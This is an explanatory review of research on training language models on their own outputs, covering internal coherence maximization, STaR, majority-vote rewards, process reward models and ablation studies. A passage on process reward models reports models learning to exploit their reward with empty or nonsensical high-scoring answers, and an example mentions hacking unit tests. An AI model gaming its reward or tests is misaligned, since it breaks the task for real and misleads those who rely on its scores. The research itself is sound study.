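# Training Language Models on Their Own Outputs: When It Brings Out Latent Abilities, and Why the Gains Spread

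## Training a model on its own answers

Self-training is a family of methods in which a machine-learning model learns from its own outputs. In outline, a researcher gives a language model questions without answers, collects what it writes, and feeds part of it back as examples in a prompt, as training data or as the basis for a reward. The model often answers more accurately afterwards, even though nobody supplied a correct answer. Researchers use these methods because human labels are expensive and not always good. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) note in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that models can copy mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit flaws in human feedback, and that both problems get worse as tasks get harder for people to judge.

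### Base models and three ways to change their answers

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, not yet to act as an assistant. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. It usually picks at random, so it can give different answers to the same question.

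Continuing a text is not always the same as answering a question. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues give an example in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, using Llama, Meta's family of open models. Llama continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt ends with a stray space, it continues with a distance in kilometres from Spain. Llama's tokens normally include the space before a word, so in training text a separate space mostly came before a number. The model still holds the fact about Paris, but the prompt doesn't bring it out. A latent capability is something a model can do given the right prompt or light training, but does not do by default. Elicitation means getting the model to show it.

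Few-shot prompting puts worked examples before the question and leaves the model unchanged; zero-shot prompting uses no examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters to make a chosen set of outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more probable. The reward usually comes from checking the answer, for example by comparing it with the known result of a sum or testing whether a program runs.

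A golden label is a trusted correct answer. A self-generated label is the model's own answer, treated as correct during training. Researchers who train models without outside labels still set golden labels aside to measure the result. They also tend to start from base models, because a chat assistant has already been trained on human judgements, which would make it hard to tell where its accuracy came from.

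### One loop, four forms

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, break most of these methods into the same steps: produce several answers to each question, have the same model judge them, and train on the ones that pass. Bootstrapping is the general word for using a model's outputs as the examples, labels or rewards of its next round. (Statisticians use it for an unrelated resampling method.)

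The loop can stall at any step. If the model always gives the same answer, there is nothing to select from. If its judgements are no better than chance, selecting answers doesn't improve accuracy, and if the model doesn't learn the selected answers well in fine-tuning, the gain is lost. Song and colleagues define the generation-verification gap as how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them, and measure it as the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers the model rates well. If 40% of a model's answers are right, and 55% of the ones it approves are right, the gap is 15 points. On maths problems, small models such as Llama-2 7B had no gap or a negative one under nearly every way of judging, although they solved some of the problems.

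The form of the loop that takes the least compute feeds the model's answers back to it as examples in the prompt. In one task from Wen and colleagues, the model has to mark a proposed solution to a school maths problem True or False. In one problem, Arnel has ten boxes of pencils. The proposed solution works out that five friends got eight pencils each, adds the ten other pencils to reach 50, and concludes that each box held five.

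Shrivastava and colleagues ran this task on a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The model first sees each solution from a random batch on its own and labels it "True" or "False", whichever has the higher probability as the next token. The researchers then place eight of these labelled solutions, four marked True and four marked False, before a solution from a fresh batch, and the model labels that one. The prompt for each test question begins with 128 examples that carry these new labels. Nobody corrects the labels, so the solution about Arnel's pencils may enter the eight-example prompt with the wrong one. It took at least two rounds of labelling for accuracy on this task to improve much.

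A prompt full of partly wrong labels can help, plausibly because it makes clear what the task is. Salience is how readily a model picks out a concept as the one that a set of examples is about. In eight marked maths solutions, that concept could be correctness or something else. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would pick out the wrong concept by adding extra punctuation to randomly chosen solutions, or a remark that some character agrees with them.

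Two related measures describe how consistent the labels in a set are with one another. Mutual predictability is how well the model can predict each label from all the others. If seven labels reflect whether the arithmetic is correct and the eighth does not, the eighth will be hard to predict. Wen and colleagues based a search procedure, internal coherence maximization, on this measure. Marking every solution True would also make the labels easy to predict, so they added a rule that two different answers to one problem cannot both be true. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines the second measure, coherence, as the joint probability of the whole set of answers, with each answer conditioned on those before it.

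A model can also be fine-tuned on labels it generated itself. Shrivastava and colleagues have a model label 512 examples, fine-tune it on them, have the updated model label the next 512, and repeat this for three passes through the training set. The model then needs no examples in its prompt, but a bad batch of labels alters the model that labels the next batch.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) added reasoning traces, the steps written out before an answer, to the loop. They prompted GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, with about ten questions that had worked reasoning, and had it write reasoning and an answer for thousands more. They kept the reasoning whenever the final answer was right, fine-tuned the original model on what they had kept, and repeated the process. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%,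 about level with the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

STaR relies on labels, since its filter compares each answer with a known correct one. Only the reasoning is the model's own. As with label-free methods, problems the model never solves contribute nothing to training, so progress stops. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and deleting the hint before training. Without such help, improvement depends on coverage, meaning whether the starting model gives good answers enough probability for sampling to find them.

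Without known answers, the responses have to be filtered some other way. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) analyses filtering by the model's own certainty. The method samples many responses to each question, keeps the one the model scores highest (for example, by the probability it assigns to the text), and fine-tunes the model on the kept responses. This shifts probability towards answers the model already scores highly, an effect the paper calls sharpening.

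The last form turns the model's outputs into a reward. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers one question many times, the most common final answer stands in for the correct one, and every attempt that reached it earns the reward. Other versions reward confidence directly. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) that all of these rewards sharpen the model's output distribution. The outcome then depends on confidence-correctness alignment, the degree to which the model's most confident or most frequent answers are correct. When the most frequent answer is wrong, the reward reinforces the mistake. In their runs, accuracy rose and later fell with every reward they used. The point at which further self-training lowers accuracy or produces degenerate output is called collapse.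 Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits maths far better than essays.

### Older versions of the idea

*Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, describes self-training as one of the earliest methods of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. One trains a classifier on the labelled examples, runs it on the unlabelled ones, keeps its most confident predictions as "pseudo-labels", retrains on everything and repeats. *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) applied this to ambiguous words such as "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. At first, only sentences where "plant" appeared with "life" or "manufacturing" had labels. A classifier trained on these sentences found new clues, such as "animal" and "equipment", and used them to label more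 sentences, which provided more clues. By the end, other clues ranked above the original two words. Accuracy in Yarowsky's tests exceeded 96%, on a par with methods that needed hand-labelled data.

It helped Yarowsky that the two senses of "plant" tend to appear near very different words. The general assumption, as Amini and colleagues put it, is that examples in the same cluster tend to share a label. Without some link of that kind between the inputs and the labels, unlabelled data adds nothing. They also describe a snowball effect, in which early wrong pseudo-labels train a classifier that makes more of them. Training a language model on its own answers has the same weakness, but it starts from what the model learned by predicting human text, whereas Yarowsky needed seed words.

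### Where the gain could come from

In the label-free loop, the model receives no outside information about which answers are right. Huang and colleagues use the data-processing inequality to explain why it is puzzling that accuracy rises anyway. Under this theorem from information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source, and training a model on its own outputs is a kind of processing.

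They propose that information can be present in a model and still be hard to extract. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no efficient method is known. A model can therefore rate an answer highly and still seldom produce it. Self-training does the difficult search in advance and stores the result. Qiu and colleagues argue that the missing supervision comes from pretraining, which makes the pipeline as a whole semi-supervised even though its last stage uses no labels. The two accounts are compatible, but neither guarantees that the answers a model rates highest are true.

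The phrase "no outside information" is not strictly accurate, because someone chose the questions, worded the prompt and decided that half the examples should say True. The rule that two different answers cannot both be true also gives a little information about the answers.

Self-training elicits an ability if the model already had it, whereas teaching adds an ability the model lacked. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the two are easy to confuse because a model with a latent ability and a model with none can start from the same zero-shot score and both improve with training. Comparing accuracy before and after training therefore doesn't show which happened. The difference matters for safety because a latent ability may take little data and computing power to bring out, so people with few resources could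 do it.

When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from roughly 2,000 examples to roughly 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained about 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning on self-generated labels gained less, and in most cases nothing, and some runs fell to 50–55% on a true/false task, which is close to chance. They infer that the larger golden runs probably taught the model something new. That seems likely, though errors in the self-generated labels could produce a similar pattern. Song and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model may also score higher merely because it has learned the answer format a benchmark expects.

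### Five meanings of "generalisation"

Researchers often say that the gains from self-training generalise, which can mean at least five different things. The weakest claim is that the model also improves on new questions of the same kind. Wen and colleagues trained on 2,560 maths solutions and tested on 2,971 others, so the gains can't be explained by the model simply memorising its own labels.

A stronger claim is that models can improve on harder questions through easy-to-hard generalisation, in which researchers train on questions that people can check and hope for improvement on questions that they can't. For example, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested it on maths word problems. The easy questions had labels known to be correct.

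Gains may also spread to other tasks, as when training on maths improves a model's programming. Emergent generalisation is change on questions, tasks, output modes or traits that the training signal didn't cover. Better programming after maths training is a much clearer example than better results on new maths problems. It is also harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a skill that both tasks use or only a habit, such as finishing its answers properly.

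An output mode is the form an answer takes. A model that has learned to mark statements True or False might also start to write more accurate prose. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to judge replies, using self-generated labels for 5,000 pairs of them. They then used this judge as the reward for training a chat assistant that writes whole replies. Because this took a separate reinforcement learning run of 250,000 episodes, the result provides little evidence about whether a change in one output mode spreads to another unaided.

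Traits are dispositions that a model shows across subjects, such as honesty, caution or a tendency to flatter. If a model trained on its own maths answers began to flatter people in conversation, one of its traits would have changed. A maths benchmark would not detect this change, so researchers have to test for it separately.

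## Experiments that recover hidden labels

Researchers can test whether a model already holds the answers to a task by hiding a benchmark's human labels and having the model label the training questions itself. They then prompt or fine-tune the model with its own labels, and use the human labels only to score it on separate test questions. They also train a second copy of the model on the human labels. If both copies score about the same, the model's own labels were nearly as useful as the human ones, and pretraining must have supplied most of the ability to tell right answers from wrong.

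The main example is internal coherence maximization (ICM), the search procedure that Wen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in January 2026. They ran it on four tasks, each recast as claims to mark True or False. The task with Arnel's pencils is GSM8K verification. In TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, each claim is a possible answer, such as that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston. In Alpaca, each claim is that one of two replies to a user's request is more helpful and harmless than the other. The last task pairs a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and each claim is that a given post is the man's.

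### The score and the search

ICM scores whole sets of labels and looks for a set with a high score. The main part of the score is mutual predictability. Take one labelled example out of the set, put all the others in the prompt, and record the probability that the model gives to the missing label. Do this for every example and add up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without example i)

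Here D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The logarithm is zero when the model gives the label a probability of 1 and falls steeply as that probability approaches zero, so a label that conflicts with the rest greatly lowers the score.

The other part, I(D), is a penalty that counts contradictions between pairs of labels. Besides the rule against two different True answers to one problem, it covers comparisons: "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be True. The combined score is

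U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30, because a high value can make the search reject too many labels.

Two thousand claims can be labelled in 2²⁰⁰⁰ ways, too many to try them all. ICM instead builds one set of labels step by step, using a search modelled on simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one.

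1. Choose a few examples (typically eight) and label them at random.
2. Choose another example, with a strong preference for unlabelled ones that have a logical link to examples already in the set. The choice can also fall on an example that already has a label, which lets the search correct mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable with the current set in the prompt.
4. Repair any contradictions this creates.
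5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is the "temperature".
6. Go back to step 2 with a slightly lower temperature.

The temperature at step n is 10/(1 + 0.99 log n), which falls from 10 at the first step to about 1.3 by step 1,000. A log-probability is never positive, so a new label lowers the score unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. If it leaves their predictability unchanged and α is 50, a label to which the model gives 99% probability lowers the score by half a point. The search keeps such a label 95% of the time at the start and 67% of the time at step 1,000. A label with 90% probability lowers the score by about five points, and the search keeps it 59% of the time at the start and less than 2% of the time at step 1,000. Shrivastava and colleagues suspected that this rule lets the model label easy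 questions first and use them as examples for harder ones.

Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions in place. This is unsurprising given the weights. The sum counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so a pair lowers the score by two points, and with α at 50, an increase of 0.04 in the total log-probability offsets that. ICM therefore repairs contradictions directly. It takes a contradictory pair, tries every permitted combination of labels for the two claims, and adopts the highest-scoring one if it improves on the current set. For example, if "5 + 5 = 8" is already labeled True and the model now labels "5 + 5 = 10" True as well, the repair can flip the old label, flip the new one, or mark both False. The repair happens before the search decides whether to keep the change, so a correct new label can lead ICM to fix an earlier mistake.

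### Four statements about honesty

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them without solving the problem. Four True/False labels allow 16 combinations, but exactly one statement in each mirrored pair should be True, which leaves four combinations.

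Two of the remaining combinations are mixed. One ranks honesty above lying but test-hacking above correct code, and the other does the reverse. A model given the label that honesty is more harmless than lying will predict that correct code ranks above test-hacking too, so the labels in a mixed set predict one another badly. That leaves False, True, False, True, which favours honesty and correct code, and its exact reverse.

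The reversed set also has no contradictions, and its rule is just as simple. It scores lower only because the model learned in pretraining roughly what "harmless" means. Suppose, for illustration, that the model assigns each label 90% probability in the honest set and 60% in the reversed one. With α at 50, the scores would be about −21 and −102.

ICM's results therefore depend a good deal on how the claim is worded. In a forum discussion with Wen and colleagues, a reader who was replicating the method attributed much of its success to words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts, along with the consistency rules. ICM can't find a concept that the wording doesn't suggest, such as a personal preference for poems about the sun.

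### Results on four tasks

The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of Llama 3.1 base models with eight billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other tasks. For the GPT-4o column, Wen and colleagues had OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o label each training example ten times and took the majority answer.

| Task | Zero-shot | Labels from the dataset | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
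| GSM8K verification | 48 | 78.1 (golden) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 92.0 (golden) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 65.5 (crowd workers) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author gender | about 65 | 80.5 (golden) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Training on ICM's labels comes within about one percentage point of training on golden labels wherever golden labels were available. Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of these results. They repeated the runs on several datasets, copied the data into a new file without the labels, and had one co-author replicate the findings with separate code on a base version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Shrivastava and colleagues later failed to reproduce two of the labelling runs with the published code, though they got most of the same gains with methods that used less compute.

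The TruthfulQA figure in the table isn't corrected for a label leak that Shrivastava and colleagues point out. The consistency rule for this dataset relies on the hidden labels, because it forces two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their true labels match. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all among the answers marked false. The rule gives all four the same label, so a model that is sure London is false also labels Saint Petersburg correctly without having to judge it separately. GPT-4o's labels came from a plain vote without this rule, so some of ICM's nine-point lead over them may be due to the leak. The leak can't explain the whole result, because accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule.

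ICM beat human supervision on Alpaca, but that supervision was fairly weak. A single crowd worker labelled each training pair, whereas the test labels were majority votes among four people. ICM's labels may simply have been less noisy than one person's. GPT-4o's labels did no better than the crowd workers'. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's own training on human judgements may have held it back.

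Author gender is the most interesting task because people are bad at it. Wen and colleagues hired five native English speakers with long experience of reading and writing. These readers picked the man's post in 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the training pairs. The Llama model reached 79.7% with ICM labels. The golden labels are the genders the bloggers reported, so researchers can check the answers even though readers can't reliably work them out.

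It is less clear how much of that score is due to ICM. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% for the same base model with no examples, ten points above the original figure, possibly because they used a different prompt format. By their measurements, the model already scored far above the annotators before any self-labelling, and labels of any kind could add only a few points.

### Model size and starting labels

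If ICM brings out knowledge a model already has, it should work better on models that have more of it. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and roughly matched them with the 70-billion-parameter one.

Wen and colleagues found a more complicated pattern when they trained reward models, which score replies for reinforcement learning. They used two Anthropic base models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and tested the results on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two replies. With ICM labels for 5,000 pairs, accuracy was 69% for Haiku and 79% for Sonnet. With Anthropic's production-grade human labels for the same number of pairs, accuracy was slightly lower for Haiku but higher for Sonnet. Sonnet's advantage with human labels came partly from two hard categories, one of chat and one of maths, where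 it reached 66% while most of the reward models were close to guessing. Better models therefore make better labels for themselves, but these don't necessarily match careful human labels.

Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs self-labelled with ICM beat those trained on 512 human-labelled pairs, by 15.2% for Haiku and 6% for Sonnet. This supports using ICM when expert labels are expensive and unlabelled examples are plentiful.

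The search starts from random labels, so an unlucky start might ruin it. Wen and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA with the smaller Llama by starting the search from random, all-correct or all-wrong labels. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Starting with every label wrong lowered accuracy moderately. The search revisits old labels and can correct them once the labels around them improve.

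The number of starting labels mattered as well. With none, the model had too little context to understand the task and labelled examples almost at random. When Wen and colleagues gave every example a random or zero-shot label at the start, the search often got stuck.

### An assistant trained without human preference labels

Building a chatbot is very different from marking claims True or False. To connect the two, Wen and colleagues trained two chat assistants in the experiment mentioned earlier. One learned from a Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on self-generated labels, and the other from a reward model trained on production-grade human labels. The training tasks mixed maths, code and following instructions.

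The ordinary search could not handle these data because it needs all the labelled examples in the prompt, and a single production example can run to thousands of tokens. Wen and colleagues replaced prompting with fine-tuning. The model first labels every pair zero-shot. The researchers then split the pairs into several parts. For each part, they fine-tune a copy of the model on the others and have it relabel that part. Where two labels contradict each other, they keep the more confident one and change the other. They then merge the parts, train the model on the new labels and repeat. Each label still comes from a model that learned from other labels, but the procedure doesn't compute U or decide whether to keep each change. The resulting assistant is therefore evidence for the general idea behind ICM, but it provides little evidence about the annealing search.

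The two assistants scored about the same on average across the RewardBench prompts. The self-supervised one scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code, where Wen and colleagues suspect the human labels were better. It also improved faster during training, 2.5 times as fast on chat.

The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, a production-grade one based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than from people, which makes them hard to interpret. If the Opus model was trained on the same sort of human labels as the second assistant's reward model, the comparison may favour the second assistant. But the Opus model and the self-labelled reward model both come from Claude models, and may share preferences, for instance in style, that human readers don't have. A blind comparison by people would help to separate these effects.

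In the June 2025 version of the paper, Wen and colleagues reported that self-supervision beat human supervision, but with a stronger model and a much longer run, the two tied. The earlier experiment used a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku for 20,000 episodes. The self-supervised reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for the human-supervised one, and its assistant won 60% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant. Both assistants were far behind Anthropic's released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

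### Moral judgements

Unlike maths problems, moral questions often have no right answer, only a widely shared one. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral claims with four open base models: two Llamas, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. The 2,024 claims came from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of crowd workers' judgements on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." ICM's labels agreed with the crowd's at least 81% of the time for every model, including the smaller Llama, which had started barely above chance.

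Fine-tuning on these labels helped a little more. For three of the four models, it slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels. The comparison isn't exact, because the fine-tuning on human labels used chat versions of the models and the fine-tuning on ICM labels used base versions.

Accuracy varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark that sorts scenarios by moral theory. On everyday morality, ICM raised Mistral from 67% to 96% and the small Llama from 65% to 86%. It also raised the small Llama from about 58% to 80% on questions of duty and fairness. Utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, were harder, with the small Llama going from 52% to 60% and the large one from 76% to 82%. One reason may be that ordinary text contains many everyday judgements of right and wrong but few comparisons between two mildly pleasant situations.

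The labels in ETHICS come from English-speaking annotators in the US, Canada and the UK, and the dataset excludes scenarios on which they disagreed. High accuracy shows that the model can reproduce these annotators' consensus, but not how it would answer contested questions or whether the consensus is right.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias. They combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, giving 8,094 claims such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models made errors on 11.97% of the claims, chat models on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. These figures may overstate how much ICM reduces bias, because the test suits it unusually well. The correct label for a given right is the same for every group, so a method that makes labels agree with one another will tend to score well if it gets most groups right to begin with. Some "errors" may also be statements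 of fact, since a model that labels a claim false could be describing the law in a particular country. All the models made far fewer errors when "have" was changed to "should have".

In a longer version of the paper, Alizadeh and colleagues also train a chat assistant, an experiment the conference version omits. ICM labelled 4,000 Norm Bank examples, and a Mistral reward model trained on them labelled the rest of the roughly 199,000. A final reward model trained on all of them reached 71.3–75.4% accuracy, close to its human-supervised equivalent. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning with this final model, the assistant won 71.7% of comparisons with one trained on human labels. Such a high win rate is odd because its reward model was no more accurate than the human-supervised one, so it would be unwise to rely on this result.

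### The opinions of different groups

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) applies ICM to questions whose right label depends on whose opinion is being predicted, unlike the moral benchmarks, where every claim has one accepted label. A 70-billion-parameter Llama base model labels survey questions as people in Turkey, for example, would answer them. The chat version then uses these examples to predict the most common Turkish answer to other questions.

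Examples with ICM labels led to 71.7% accuracy on national surveys, compared with 71.2% for examples with the real survey answers. The figures were 81.9% and 81.0% for American political groups, and 78.7% and 79.2% for predicting which replies different kinds of user prefer. The chat model also wrote free-form answers to political questions, and a model scored these from one to five on how well they represented each group. ICM scored slightly lower on this test, at 4.29 against 4.44.

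Some failures don't show in the averages. ICM did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria, Russia or American independents, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. OLMo-3 7B, the weakest of six models, did worse with ICM examples than zero-shot on three of the four benchmarks.

Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the model had read too little text from some populations, and they tried adding a few real survey answers. For Nigeria, adding answers to the four questions where the model's labels were least certain raised accuracy by about 33 points to 70%. Adding answers to four randomly chosen questions raised it to only 42%. But Britain was also among the three countries with the lowest accuracy, and a shortage of British text is unlikely to explain that.

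### Judging reasoning step by step

A process reward model judges each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Training one normally requires people to mark the first wrong step in thousands of solutions, or known final answers from which to infer that step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one without either in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

Suppose we want to score the proposal that the first mistake in a five-step solution is in step three. The researchers put a plus sign after steps one and two and a minus sign after step three, then add up the log-probabilities that a language model gives to these signs. The proposal with the highest total is the model's prediction. Scoring one solution at a time like this is the usual way to use a language model as a judge.

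The new part is scoring about 13 solutions together in a single prompt, each after the earlier solutions and their proposed marks, so the total score measures a form of coherence. As in ICM, trivial labels could score very high. This happened if the marks put the first mistake at step one in every solution, or found no mistakes in any of them. Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when more than about three-quarters of a batch falls into these two patterns. They then used reinforcement learning to train a process reward model to propose marks with a high joint score.

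On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, the trained model beat the one-at-a-time judge on all four sets of maths problems. The F1 score, which here combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, rose from 49.8 to 58.3 on school maths and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest set, which has olympiad-level problems. Gadetsky and colleagues concede that the best supervised models may still do better at this task.

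The process reward model was also used to choose the best of eight answers from a maths model. Averaged over three benchmarks, the chosen answer was right 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0–60.8% for nine supervised process reward models. Picking a correct answer whenever one of the eight was correct would have scored 69.1%. The supervised models all scored within one point of each other, so this test barely separates good process reward models from mediocre ones, and a tie on it is weak evidence of equal quality.

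The unsupervised reward gave a clearer result in reinforcement learning. A small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, averaged about 47% on the three benchmarks after training with it, compared with 43% after training on a reward for correct final answers. A 7-billion-parameter maths model also trained with it for the full run without collapsing. With a supervised process reward model trained on the same solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit the reward within 50 training steps, and its training collapsed. On a general 7-billion-parameter model, both rewards eventually failed. The supervised reward led to empty or nonsensical answers that scored highly, and the unsupervised one led to answers that stopped after a single step.

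This work is less strictly self-training than ICM. The judge was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model already trained on human feedback, though not on labels for individual reasoning steps. In the reinforcement learning runs, its judgements were also used to train smaller models, so some of their improvement could come from learning from a more capable model.

### Known answers and training data

Every benchmark in these experiments has golden labels, which are needed for scoring. For most of the benchmarks, this also means that people can answer the questions and have written about them. A model's training data may therefore include discussions of the same questions, or the benchmark itself.

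Wen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that memorised answers explain their results. Llama's zero-shot accuracy was close to chance on most tasks, and they had changed the format of GSM8K and TruthfulQA. They also note that Qwen models, unlike Llama models, improve on some benchmarks even with random rewards, which is a sign of leaked test data. This makes the Qwen results for process reward models harder to trust.

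Zero-shot accuracy near chance is only weak evidence against memorisation, though, because ICM is designed to elicit knowledge that a model doesn't show when asked directly, and that could include memorised answers. The Claude experiment is better evidence, because Anthropic's preference data were not in the model's pretraining text. But in that experiment self-supervision only matched human supervision overall, and it did worse on maths and code.

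Even without any leak, these experiments can't distinguish a model that tracks the truth from one that tracks what well-informed people believe, because truth and informed belief almost always agree on a benchmark. TruthfulQA doesn't solve this, because its questions target popular mistakes whose corrections are also easy to find in print. Predicting an author's gender comes closest to a task beyond human judgement, but the bloggers had supplied those answers themselves.

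If nobody knew the answers to a task, researchers could not check whether ICM had found the concept they meant. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, that the method gives people only limited control over the resulting model's behavior, and that someone still has to write the task description or the principles the model should follow.

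## Experiments that remove or randomise the signal

When a model trained on its own labels matches one trained on golden labels, the labels may have carried useful information, or the model may only have needed examples to identify the task. Researchers can separate these explanations with an ablation, which removes one part of a method and measures how much performance drops, or with a control that replaces the labels or rewards with random ones. If random labels produce most of the gain, the content of the model's own labels can explain only the rest.

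### Taking ICM apart

Shrivastava and colleagues ran such tests on the four tasks from the original ICM experiments, with the same Llama base models. They listed five components that could explain ICM's results: the randomly labelled examples it starts from, bootstrapping, labelling confident answers first, the consistency rule, and mutual predictability. They then built simple methods from the first four, without the search for mutually predictable labels.

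To test randomly labelled examples alone, the researchers put a few training examples before each test question, with half marked True and half False at random. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on GSM8K verification and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, one example with a random label came within a point of what golden examples achieved.

This fits an earlier finding in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) that replacing the labels in few-shot prompts with random ones barely lowered accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still showed the model which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to format an answer.

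Correct labels did matter on GSM8K verification. With random labels, accuracy peaked at about 61% with four examples, whereas with golden labels it kept rising to about 68% at 16 examples. On the author gender task, random labels made the model significantly less accurate than it was with no examples. It already scored about 75% without examples, so it probably understood the task, and wrong labels could only mislead it.

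Bootstrapped few-shot prompting is meant to close the remaining gap without golden labels. The model's zero-shot labels go into eight-example prompts, and the labels those prompts produce go into 128-example prompts for the test questions. For fine-tuning, Shrivastava and colleagues used 32-example prompts in the last step and trained on the resulting labels.

Further rounds or longer prompts added one or two points at most. Starting from random labels instead of zero-shot ones made little difference. On author gender, one round matched golden examples. Shrivastava and colleagues also tried keeping only the 64 most confident True labels and 64 most confident False labels out of every 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but over more rounds it did little better than choosing examples at random.

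They summarise the results as the share recovered of the gap between the zero-shot score and the score with many golden examples in the prompt. Random labels recovered 53–93% of this gap, depending on the task, and bootstrapping with consistency recovered 83–100%. For iterative fine-tuning, the gap is between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels. Random labels recovered 62–96% of that gap, and bootstrapping with consistency recovered 91–99%.

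### Why consistency helps so much

Shrivastava and colleagues removed the contradictions from a model's zero-shot labels, using no examples in the prompt and no search. On Alpaca and GSM8K verification, fine-tuning on the resulting labels worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on golden labels. For each maths problem, they found the proposed solution that the model was most confident in. If the model gave it a higher probability of being true than false, they marked it and any others with the same numerical answer True, and the rest False.

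The Alpaca results suggest why this works. Suppose the model gives a 70% probability of True to "A is better than B" and 60% to "B is better than A". If it labels each claim separately, it calls both True, and exactly one label is wrong. A model that always did this would score 50%, the zero-shot accuracy Wen and colleagues reported for Alpaca. Comparing the two probabilities cancels the model's general tendency to say True and keeps its preference for A. A model can therefore have usable judgements even when its zero-shot accuracy is at chance.

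Consistency did not come close to matching golden fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, even though the rule there leaks information about the hidden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues describe another way ICM could exploit this leak. For the question about the biggest European city without a national government, a prompt that marks all four answers True contradicts itself, so the model may predict its labels less well, and ICM may favour the all-False set for that reason alone.

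When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule on Alpaca, the search almost always ended with the same label on every example. Across tasks, however, removing it often left the best runs as good as before and mainly made results more variable, so they consider mutual predictability the most important component. Shrivastava and colleagues instead credit bootstrapping and consistency. The two explanations overlap, because a bootstrap chooses each label in light of earlier ones and so tends to raise mutual predictability without measuring it. The ablations cast doubt on the need for a computationally intensive search.

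### Reproduction problems and cost

Shrivastava and colleagues could not compare their methods with a working copy of ICM. They ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed, but label accuracy fell during the search. On Alpaca, it rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished a batch of 256. On author gender, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would make the comparison unfair, because finding the peak requires golden labels.

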